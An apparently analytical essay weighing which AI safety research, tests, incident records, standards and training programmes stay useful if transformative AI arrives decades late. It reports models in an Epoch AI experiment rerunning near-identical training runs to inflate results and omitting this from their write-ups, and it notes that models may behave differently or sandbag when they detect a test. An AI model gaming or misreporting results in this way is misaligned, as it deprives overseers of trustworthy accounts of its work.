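MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the institute's 2017 programme had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. MIRI gave it up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon it thought AGI might arrive. The announcement applied only to that programme, and the same update praised infra-Bayesianism and a new framework by Scott Garrabrant for describing agents that have no fixed boundary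 with their surroundings.

In 2024, MIRI eliminated its Agent Foundations team as part of a change of strategy, and the team's members had to find other support (Demski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). MIRI had already decided that policy and communications would probably matter more than research. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI now wanted governments to suspend work on the most advanced AI.

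Language models were part of the reason MIRI changed course. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible that someone could build world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, about 2032, though one researcher said 52 years. But Soares had given up on the 2017 programme almost two years before ChatGPT came out. MIRI also changed course because the public and politicians took its warnings more seriously than it had expected, which made policy look less hopeless.

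Language models probably also hurt the 2017 programme by giving companies a way to build very capable AI without a theory of intelligence. Anyone offering new foundations would have to persuade those companies to abandon a method that worked and was starting to make a lot of money.

Commenters on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* argue about whether deep learning has undermined MIRI's views. One quotes a review in which Clara Collier objects that MIRI's conclusions haven't changed, even though today's systems are completely different from the ones Yudkowsky described in 2008. A MIRI employee replies that the systems' design was never crucial, because any system powerful enough to do what people want would be extremely hard to make safe. The employee also calls Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time" and says a later research push produced essentially nothing.

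The employee may be right about the danger, but an argument that reaches the same conclusion about every design cannot help a company choose between designs. General theory has had the same problem in practice.

### What a late arrival would prove

If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2051, MIRI will have been wrong about its deadline, but that won't show that its theory was right. Soares considered three explanations: poor execution, a hard subject, and a flawed theory. Extra decades would help with the first two but not the third. Stronger evidence for the theory would be a theorem that let developers rule out a serious failure in a real system before they saw it happen, but nobody has produced one yet.

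More time also helps only if people keep doing the research. MIRI closed its theory team in 2024 because it expected AI to arrive before the work could be finished, and a long delay would make that decision look worse. The decision may still have been right, because the work might not have succeeded even with 50 more years. The record so far doesn't settle whether it would have.

General theory would be most useful if technical obstacles stalled AI progress for decades. Much of the work on language models would then lose its value, and companies looking for a new paradigm might want a theory of intelligence. The danger is that a theory good enough to guide alignment might also help somebody end the stall. MIRI kept much of its research private for fear of speeding up AI. In a deliberate slowdown, theorists would also have extra decades, but they would compete with colleagues who could spend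 that time experimenting on real models.

### Raising human intelligence

Soares and Yudkowsky have drawn a more drastic conclusion from the slow progress. According to Bourgon, both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather people became much more intelligent before working on it. Soares adds that regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume AI development, whereas success at human enhancement would be much easier to recognise.

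Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped to write the logical induction papers, now works on human enhancement. Benson-Tilsen's survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, covers several approaches and sums them up in a table of what it repeatedly calls "made-up numbers". In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a guide to possible projects, Benson-Tilsen prefers reproductive genetics, which seems likely to work technically and could also reduce the risk of disease. The plan has roughly four steps:

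1. Find genetic variants that affect intelligence, by comparing the DNA and abilities of a very large number of people.
2. Produce a healthy embryo with an unusually large number of the helpful variants, by selection or editing.
3. Have the child and wait for it to grow up.
4. Hope that the adult chooses to work on alignment and is much better at it than today's researchers.

Choosing among ordinary embryos would not be enough. Suppose a genetic score explains a share *s* of the variation in intelligence. The embryo with the highest score out of *n* should then exceed the average embryo by about

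15 × √(*s*/2) × *m*

Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ out of *n* would gain about 15 × *m* × √(*s*/2) IQ points, where *s* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread. The *s* is halved because siblings differ less in their genes than unrelated people do, and *m* is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws typically is. For ten embryos, *m* is 1.54, so a score that explained 10% of the variation would gain about 5 points. Some parents might want that, but it wouldn't produce people who could solve problems that defeat the best mathematicians alive.

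Editing could in principle do far more. A commenter on *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* estimates that a few hundred edits to one cell could make someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Doing the same for an adult would almost certainly require editing billions of cells. The estimate assumes that researchers know which variants cause higher intelligence, but most studies only find stretches of DNA associated with it. Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up so far outside the normal range, and each edit could damage something else.

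Starting with weaker methods is hard too. In an *FAQ* on the subject, Benson-Tilsen notes that it is hard to find a good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone who had such a reason could probably develop the method into a strong one.

Timing is a serious practical objection to human enhancement. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post in favour of it, points out that an enhanced child would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. If clinics could start tomorrow, the first children would be born in late 2027 and become researchers between 2047 and 2052. If the technology took ten years to develop, they would become researchers between about 2057 and 2062. Many people now plan for transformative AI in 2028. Even if it arrived twenty years later, in 2048, that would still be too early for them to help.

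According to the post, speeding up the work by ten years would still be worthwhile if AI is 40 to 50 years away. The expert panel's forecasts described earlier imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2065, or about 13% for a ten-year window within that period. A ten-year head start would therefore have roughly a 13% chance of deciding whether the world had any enhanced researchers in time. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, that chance would be close to zero.

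The ethical objections are at least as serious. A child cannot agree to the risks of editing, and could pass any mistakes on to their own children. Rich families would probably get access first. Governments have a terrible record of deciding who should have children, and even a voluntary programme might put pressure on parents. Many countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, other scientists condemned the experiment, and a court later sent him to prison.

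Enhanced people would also have plans of their own. Some might find alignment boring, and others might join AI companies and speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, expects that making people more intelligent would lower the risk from AI, but asks for counterarguments and is open to giving up the work. Enhancement would be much less worrying if governments had already stopped the development of dangerous AI, as Soares and Yudkowsky want. Without such a halt, the plan needs a very long delay and a good deal of luck in what the enhanced people choose to do.

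### Competition from AI researchers

AI systems now prove major open conjectures. Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is correct, so people don't have to trust the system that found it. So it is much less useful for a person to start spending years in 2026 on a hard proof that nobody needs until 2051. AI will probably be able to find most such proofs long before then, at very little cost.

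AI would have more trouble choosing what to prove. Once somebody had written down the logical induction criterion, a system good at mathematics might have found a proof fairly quickly that some algorithm satisfies it. But Garrabrant and colleagues first had to see that a condition about traders was the right one, and proof-checking software can't confirm that a definition captures good reasoning.

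A test by the research group Epoch AI gives some evidence that this kind of open-ended work is still hard for AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised AI chip and no internet access. For comparison, they used a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

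GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after leaving out gains that didn't count and adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although its write-up reported a gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and left most of this out of their write-ups.

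Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still failed to match its results, so the difficulty wasn't only having the idea. The comparison was harsh, because Owen and Bye chose a human project that had succeeded, and most human attempts at a new method fail too. A single experiment on training techniques can't show how well AI would do at decision theory. But the result fits the separate finding, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that agents do best where success is easy to verify.

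Newer models already help a lot on tasks with a clear score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours.

Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so a weakness measured in October 2026 is poor evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2051 if it keeps improving. Continued improvement would probably make most theory from the 2020s redundant well before anyone needs it. If progress instead stalls for technical reasons, AI might stay good at proofs but poor at choosing questions for many years, and human work on definitions would keep much more of its value.

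Formally verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years, but cheap AI labour could make similar proofs practical for far more software. People would still have to write specifications that describe what they want, so early work on specifications is more worthwhile than early work on proofs.

AI could also speed up genetic research, but it can't make children grow up faster, so human enhancement will still take decades unless somebody finds a method that works on adults. By 2060, AI may do alignment research better than any human, so people might not need enhanced researchers. The strongest remaining reason to want them is that people may not be able to trust AI's research and would need someone intelligent enough to check it.

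### Handing unfinished theory to AI

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AIs capable of research make unfinished theory more worthwhile. Nesov accepts that decision theory and agent foundations might take humans decades to make practical, but people could give future AIs an incomplete research agenda to continue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Even partial progress made shortly before AIs take over the research could therefore be useful.

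This argument also holds if transformative AI arrives late. If AI can do good research by 2035 and transformative AI arrives in 2051, theorists can hand their agendas over to AI in 2035 and have 16 years to see the results. Work done in 2026 then has to stay useful for nine years rather than 25.

Nesov's readers disagree about who would direct the AIs that do research. One thinks company leaders would decide what the systems study, so a theory will be pursued only if people inside the companies respect it. Another replies that companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, which anyone can use to work on a neglected problem. That reply is weaker if companies keep their best research systems for themselves, or use most of their computing power on their own projects.

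Another reader thinks short timelines make this research about a tenth as useful, because the same people could work on present systems or policy instead. If agent foundations is heading in the wrong direction, handing it over to AIs might also lead them to repeat the mistake on a much larger scale. The reader suspects that theorists favor Nesov's argument because it lets them keep doing what they already do. That may be true of some, but their motive doesn't make the argument wrong.

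The hardest problem is knowing whether to trust an AI's research. The models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their results on a task where researchers could check them by rerunning the experiments. If a future model claimed to have found a better definition of a safe agent, there would be no experiment to rerun. One of Nesov's readers therefore suggests that it would be most useful to prepare a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can ever work. For a theorist in 2026, that probably means recording which definitions failed and why, since researchers rarely publish these failures and an AI could otherwise spend years rediscovering them.

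## Shared tools, tests and technical standards

Most of what alignment researchers share needs maintenance, whereas a published theorem stays true without it. They rely on software for running and studying models, sets of test questions, records of past accidents, and standards for how companies should manage risk. Whether any of this is still useful in 2051 depends on who maintains it as well as on who built it.

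| Infrastructure | Upkeep it needs | Who usually pays | If upkeep stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | New questions, corrected answers, secrecy | Charities and AI companies | Scores stop separating good models from better ones within a few years |
| Incident records | New entries in a consistent form | Governments and charities | Old entries survive, but the series has a gap |
| Evaluation software | Changes for new models, security fixes | Governments and companies | It starts failing on new models in a year or two |
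| Standards | Regular revision, trained auditors | Companies, through fees and staff time | People go on citing an outdated text |
| Computing clusters | Power, repairs, replacement chips | Companies and governments | The hardware is worth little within a decade |

### Why test questions wear out

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. In early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues) reported a best score of 8% on the full set, by OpenAI's o1. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

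Unlike o1, Fable 5.2 could use tools such as web search, but tools probably explain only a small part of the rise. An online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Taking the scores as they stand, the share of questions that the best model got wrong fell from 92% to 26% in about 22 months. It therefore halved roughly once a year, compared with the half-life of 4 to 16 years estimated earlier for research on language models. The peer-reviewed version of the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, came out in *Nature* in January 2026, more than halfway through those 22 months.

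A test is saturated when the leading models all score close to the highest mark anyone can get, so their scores no longer show which is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 widely used tests of language models. For each test they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and divided it by the random error they would expect in that gap. Calling the result R, they measured saturation as

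S = e^(−R²)

which is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They counted a test as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 qualified.

The finding that nearly half of the tests are worn out depends heavily on one assumption. To stop enormous tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the random error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the best model gets 74% on a 2,500-question test and the fifth-best gets 70%. Treating the test as 50 questions gives an expected error of 9 points, so S is 0.82 and the test counts as highly saturated. Using all 2,500 questions gives an error of 1.3 points and an S of almost zero. When they recalculated S with the full number of questions, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five categories.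 The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of worn-out tests.

About 43% of tests under two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. But the study left out tests without recent scores, which probably removed many that people had already abandoned as too easy. Tests with more questions held up better, as did tests written by experts, though less clearly.

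Scores can also rise because answers have leaked. People discuss test questions online, developers collect that text for training, and the next model may reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. Scale AI says it removed exam questions that were easy to find by searching and replaced some of them from a reserve. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and used another model to check the transcripts for signs of copying. Somebody has to keep that list up to date for as long as people use the test.

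Keeping test questions private may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to settle the matter. Questions are also hard to keep private when a model runs on its developer's computers, because testing it means sending the questions there. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract puzzles, declined to run its official tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private questions.

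Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may act differently when it detects signs of a test. It might follow the rules more carefully than it would for a customer, or do badly on purpose when the test is for dangerous skills. This probably gets worse as a test ages, because descriptions of it end up in training data and later models can recognise its style even when the questions are new. The scores may look normal throughout, so people could go on trusting a test for years after it stopped working.

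### Making new questions

Questions are easier to replace if there is an established way to write them. Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 experts tested draft questions on several leading models. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and these went to human reviewers. The procedure doesn't depend on how the models work, so people could repeat it in 2051 with a completely different kind of AI.

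The procedure depends on experts who know things that the best models don't, and on reviewers who can spot mistakes. The reviewers missed many mistakes even in 2025. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, while the exam's makers put the figure nearer 18%. If a tenth of all the official answers were wrong, a perfect system would score about 90%, and a score of 74.2% would be closer to the maximum than it looks.

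The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5's score on it at 68%. The better answer key makes scores more reliable, but it hasn't given the exam many more years of use.

Forecasting tournaments may stay useful longest. Nobody can leak the answer to a question about next year's events, there are always new events to ask about, and anyone can score the forecasts afterwards. But they only measure forecasting. Testing whether an agent will hide its mistakes requires people to keep building new, realistic situations, which costs money every year.

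### Incident records

A record of accidents gains value as it gets longer. To find out whether a safety rule passed in 2040 worked, a government will need accident figures from before 2040. Nobody can collect those afterwards, because companies will have deleted logs and retired models, and the people involved will have changed jobs.

The most useful precedent is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, started the list in 1999. It has grown from 321 entries that year to over 300,000, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026). Even the numbering format needed upkeep. MITRE had to extend it in 2014 because the original had room for only 9,999 flaws a year.

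In April 2025 MITRE warned that government funding for the 25-year-old CVE list was about to run out. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract with only hours to spare. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. Without the extension, CPO Magazine reports, the old records would have stayed available on the code-sharing site GitHub, but new entries would have stopped. Security teams would then have had no shared way to name new flaws.

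Funding for the CVE programme now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites people close to the programme who think it has moved from competing for leftover funds to a protected line in CISA's budget. This is hard to confirm because MITRE has not shown the contract even to the programme's own board. The board's January minutes (CVE Board, 2026) record that a member asked again to see it and MITRE again could not provide it.

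The list's growth has also created a backlog. More than 67,000 entries were added in 2026 by mid-September, or about 260 a day, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). A flaw's number alone doesn't show how serious it is, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to aim to add a severity score and other details to every entry. Its staff did this for almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than the year before, but still fell behind, according to Security Boulevard's *NIST, Overrun by Massive Numbers of Submitted CVEs, Limits Analysis Work* (2026).

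In April 2026 NIST limited this work to flaws that meet certain criteria. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* quotes NIST computer scientist Harold Booth as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there". A specialist in software identifiers told Starks that a growing share of new entries have no machine-readable name for the affected software. A database can therefore grow while the quality of its entries falls, which makes it harder to compare one decade with another.

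AI has no incident record as well established as CVE, the public catalogue of software security flaws. The AI Incident Database began in 2020 and had collected more than a thousand incidents by 2025, mostly from news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. A rise in either count could reflect more accidents or just more articles. Other people can usually reproduce a software flaw, but a news story about an AI accident rarely includes the model version, instructions or logs needed to find the cause. California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars had a similar weakness, and a decade of them proved to be of little use.

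The most useful step now is probably to agree on a few facts that every AI incident report must include, such as the date, the exact model, its permissions and the resulting harm, and to keep that list unchanged for decades. The accidents of the 2020s would be a poor guide to how systems built on a new paradigm fail, but the records would still show how quickly companies notice accidents and whether they fix the causes.

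### Evaluation software

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a model and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, lets it use tools inside a sealed-off environment, scores the results and saves a detailed log. Inspect works with any system that accepts messages and sends back answers, so the same test can run on models from different companies. With some changes, it could probably run on a new kind of AI too, as long as that AI still took instructions in text.

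More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its testing platform on it. Sharing saves these groups a lot of work, but if AISI stopped maintaining Inspect, several of the main independent testers would have trouble at the same time.

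Most of the work comes after the first release. By June 2026, the GitHub page for AISI's *inspect_ai* listed 6,128 sets of code changes, about eight a day since May 2024. The code needs updating because companies change how their models connect to other software, new models need new features, and a hole in the sealed-off environment where agents are tested could let a capable one out. AISI also says serious testing needs much more than Inspect, including somewhere to run untrusted code and computers to host models. It has published its methods in an Engineering Playbook so other teams don't have to start from nothing.

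If the British government stopped paying, someone else could take over the code. That happened with Gym, the software OpenAI released in 2016 for testing agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI stopped developing it, and since 2022 the non-profit Farama Foundation has maintained a successor, Gymnasium.

Some shared software has lasted for decades. The Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, published in 1979, defined a short list of standard operations on lists of numbers, and later extensions covered grids of numbers. Chip makers still write their own versions, and today's AI programs use them constantly. The original code would be slow on a modern chip, but the names and definitions of the operations survived because nearly all scientific software needs them and chip makers pay to rewrite the underlying code. Nothing in AI testing is as settled as these operations, so the AI testing tool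 Inspect is unlikely to last as long. Its logs might last, if people in 2051 want to compare their AI with the models of 2026.

### Technical standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A company that follows it has to set a policy, assign responsibility to named people, assess risks and audit itself, and an outside auditor can then certify it. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. ISO/IEC 23894, published earlier in 2023, gives guidance on AI risk but offers no certification.

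ISO's members review each standard at least every five years and vote to keep, revise or withdraw it. The AI management standard would go through about five reviews before 2051. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, has lasted this way since 1987, with revisions in 1994, 2000, 2008 and 2015. Companies pay for certificates because their customers ask for them, and those fees keep auditors in business whether or not anyone believes in transformative AI.

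These standards last because they specify very little about the technology, which also limits their use. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define a dangerous capability or give a test for one. A company that followed and documented its own procedures could probably be certified and still train a system that nobody can control. A standard with detailed tests for language models would be more useful in 2026 but might be obsolete by 2035. UL 4600, the driverless-car standard described earlier, is a better template because engineers have to make the case that a vehicle is safe but can build it however they like. A similar standard for AI would probably be worth more after a long delay than a management standard or a fixed list of tests.

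### Computing clusters

Computers are among the worst things safety researchers could buy if transformative AI comes decades late, though they often want their own to avoid depending on AI companies. The big cloud companies mostly assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was changing so fast.

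Chips also break. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault in a year, although a fault doesn't always mean the chip is beyond repair. With care, chips can run for longer than the lifespan used in the accounts. Microsoft, for example, rented out machines with Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip, until September 2025.

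A chip usually becomes uneconomic before it wears out. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. Ten doublings over 25 years would make computing about a thousand times cheaper. A cluster that cost $1 billion in 2026 could then do no more work in 2051 than $1 million of new hardware. The buildings and grid connections would keep more of their value.

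A safety group that expects a long wait should therefore rent computing power and save the rest of its money. If a funding collapse made used chips cheap, buying some for a few years of research might be sensible. The main exception is a war that destroys the chip factories, because a working cluster could then be extremely valuable for as long as anyone could repair it.

### Design choices that make infrastructure last

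Infrastructure lasts longer if it doesn't depend on one type of model. A CVE number can refer to a flaw in any program, and Inspect needs only a system that answers messages. But such general tools can't do much with a model's internals, so software for interpretability research will probably always need rebuilding when model designs change.

Open formats let someone new take over when the first maintainer stops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* recommends a successor to CVE that would keep all the existing numbers and data. It would only number and catalogue security flaws, and governments would build their own services on top. The same arrangement would be sensible for AI incidents. Current test questions have to stay secret because their answers leak, but test makers can still publish their procedure and retired questions.

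A funded maintainer matters even more, because someone has to keep open records up to date. The US government has been the only funder of CVE, the public list of software security flaws, since 1999, so the program nearly ended when one contract was about to lapse. Others have since made backup plans, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system for identifying flaws. These backups make a complete stop less likely, but they could also produce two incompatible lists.

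In June 2026, legislators planned to use the annual defence bill to write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials then warned that fixed rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The best law for a vulnerability list meant to last decades would probably guarantee funding and leave the format to the people who maintain the list.

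Shared infrastructure is easiest to keep funded if people need it long before transformative AI arrives. Security teams use CVE numbers every day, so a threat to the list's funding in 2025 caused alarm within hours. If a test existed only for superhuman AI, hardly anyone would notice if it disappeared in 2035. An incident database that insurers and hospitals use every week is more likely to last until 2051 than one that only alignment researchers read, even if the researchers' database has better data.

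## Researchers, training programmes and money

A tool or database can last until 2051 only if there are people to maintain it and money to pay them. Both can grow during a long wait, but people also retire, lose interest or take better-paid jobs, and funding can disappear within a week.

### How a field grows and shrinks

Some early trainees of MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with experienced AI safety researchers, went on to teach and employ later ones. Ryan Kidd took an introductory AI safety course while finishing a physics PhD in Queensland, then joined the MATS pilot. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that he sent an organiser a document explaining how he would improve the programme. He soon joined the team, which he has co-led since late 2022. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, whose staff now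 mentor MATS trainees.

How fast this compounds depends on recruitment minus departures. If recruits each year equal a share *r* of the workforce and a share *d* leaves, a field of N people has this many after *t* years:

N × (1 + r − d)^t

Suppose a field starts with 1,100 people and recruits 15% of its size every year.

| Leave each year | Net growth | Workforce after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 11,900 |
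| 10% | 5% | 3,700 |
| 15% | 0% | 1,100 |
| 20% | −5% | 300 |

If departures rise from 5% to 10% a year, only 55 more people leave in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice. But after 25 years the field is less than a third of the size it would have been at 5%.

The formula assumes that a bigger field recruits more people. If funders instead pay for a fixed number of places each year, the workforce levels off at that number divided by the annual departure rate. With 150 recruits a year, it approaches 3,000 people if 5% leave annually, and 1,500 if 10% do. The formula also counts every departure equally, but Kidd says good mentors are much rarer than good trainees. If the mentors leave, recruitment falls too, and the field shrinks faster than the table implies.

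### How many people work on AI safety

A count from September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full-time in the field, with 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's count for 2022 was 300 on technical research and 100 on the rest. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 grows by 21% a year. If that growth continued until 2050, there would be about 70,000 technical researchers, although the field would probably run out of people who are easy to persuade to join long before then.

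These figures are rough. The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there thought 18 was closer. It may overcount elsewhere, since someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

The growth rate is even less certain than the total. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says the field grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, which is more than 50% a year. The published count gives only a current staff figure for each organisation. If the curve applies that figure to every year since the organisation was founded, it overstates the early workforce and understates growth.

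There doesn't seem to be a comparable head count for 2026, but training has expanded greatly. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows this year, and only around 300 fellows for other roles. That is nearly twice as many research fellows as there were jobs of any kind in the 2025 count. The number of new people is smaller, because some take several fellowships (about a fifth of the 647 alumni in one dataset had done more than one). But they still can't all find safety jobs unless the field grows extremely fast.

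The field is short of people who can run programmes. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it was hiring someone to help run it. This shortage matters more if transformative AI arrives late, because a field that has to last 25 years needs teachers and managers more than it needs another large class of junior researchers.

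### Where trainees end up

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programmes do. In its 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Only 1.4% were working on making AI more powerful.

But only 72 people answered, 46% of the roughly 157 alumni of the first four programmes. The 78% who worked on alignment were 56 people. If none of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment, the true figure was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. People who had left the field probably had less reason to fill in the form.

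The other evidence is no stronger. When MATS followed up one group of trainees about five months after their programme, only 18 people replied. A 2025 survey got 123 responses, but MATS warns in its analysis that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The analysis is also inconsistent, since its table shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text below gives 50–80% or more.

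In 2026 MATS advertised that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, though another of its announcements gives that figure only for people who finished before 2025. If those alumni had finished two and a half years earlier on average, and the other 20% had left the field at a steady rate, about 8.5% were leaving each year. At that rate, 11% would remain after 25 years. The real share might well be higher, since people who dislike a field tend to leave early. Nobody can check yet, because MATS began in 2021.

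Some people who leave safety work move to capabilities work. MATS staff more recently estimated that about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, a far lower ratio than the 2024 survey suggested.

It is also unclear how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. At least $70 million has gone into such programmes. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might have entered the field without the programme.

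An early version of the course run by BlueDot Impact, a training charity, took 342 people in 2022 at a cost of £440 each. At the start 18 of them worked on AI safety, and later 123 did. Dividing the total cost by the 105 extra people gives about £1,400 per person. But 85 of those 105 had already said they wanted to work in the field. Counting only the other 20, who had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, gives about £7,500 each, which is still cheap if they stay for decades.

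Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got into a training programme with those who just missed. Selectors can barely tell these two groups apart, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. There are plenty of near misses to study, as MATS had about 2,200 applicants for some 120 places in summer 2026. One objection is that a few outstanding trainees, who are never close to the cutoff, may produce most of a programme's value. Thomas-Walters replies that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without the programme.

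Kidd resists a stricter test, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants, because he expects AGI within a few years and thinks every cohort counts. He also says the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, even if they would have joined eventually. Both arguments are reasonable if AGI comes soon, but a late arrival undermines them. Starting a career six months sooner makes little difference if the work isn't needed until 2051, and waiting 18 months for good evidence would be a small loss compared with running the wrong kind of programme for 25 years.

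### The 37 grants of 2015

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held what it called the first grant competition of its kind. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that almost 300 teams applied. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,186,000. The largest grant was $1.5 million, and the other 36 averaged about $150,000 each, for up to three years of work.

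Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of all 37 teams. The table lists recipients whose later careers are easy to trace, so it over-represents people who became well known.

| Recipient | Subject of the 2015 grant | The person since then | The work since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | A research centre on AI strategy and policy | Still writes about AI; left Oxford in 2024 | The centre has gone, but AI governance is now a field |
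| Stuart Russell | Teaching machines human values | Founded a safety research centre at Berkeley | Still a central problem |
| Paul Christiano | Human oversight of AI | Co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from preferences | Still a central problem |
| Owain Evans | Inferring values from human behaviour | Leads a group testing language models | Developers mostly use other methods |
| Katja Grace | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | Still works on it | Its surveys of AI researchers continue |
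| Long Ouyang | Programs that write programs | Led the InstructGPT paper at OpenAI | Language models took over the task |
| Daniel Weld | Ethics for planning programs | Works mainly on how people use AI | Few people use the approach |
| Manuela Veloso | AI that explains its decisions | Went to JPMorgan in 2018 to lead AI research | Still a problem, with different methods |

Five of the eight clearly stayed with AI safety or its governance for a decade. Their specific methods held up less well. The small grants look especially good in hindsight. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported a grant of $49,310, to be spent with a smaller grant on one part-time researcher and a few extras. AI Impacts later ran the 2016 survey of experts that forecasters still check. Christiano got $50,000 two years before the preference-learning paper that led to ChatGPT's training method.

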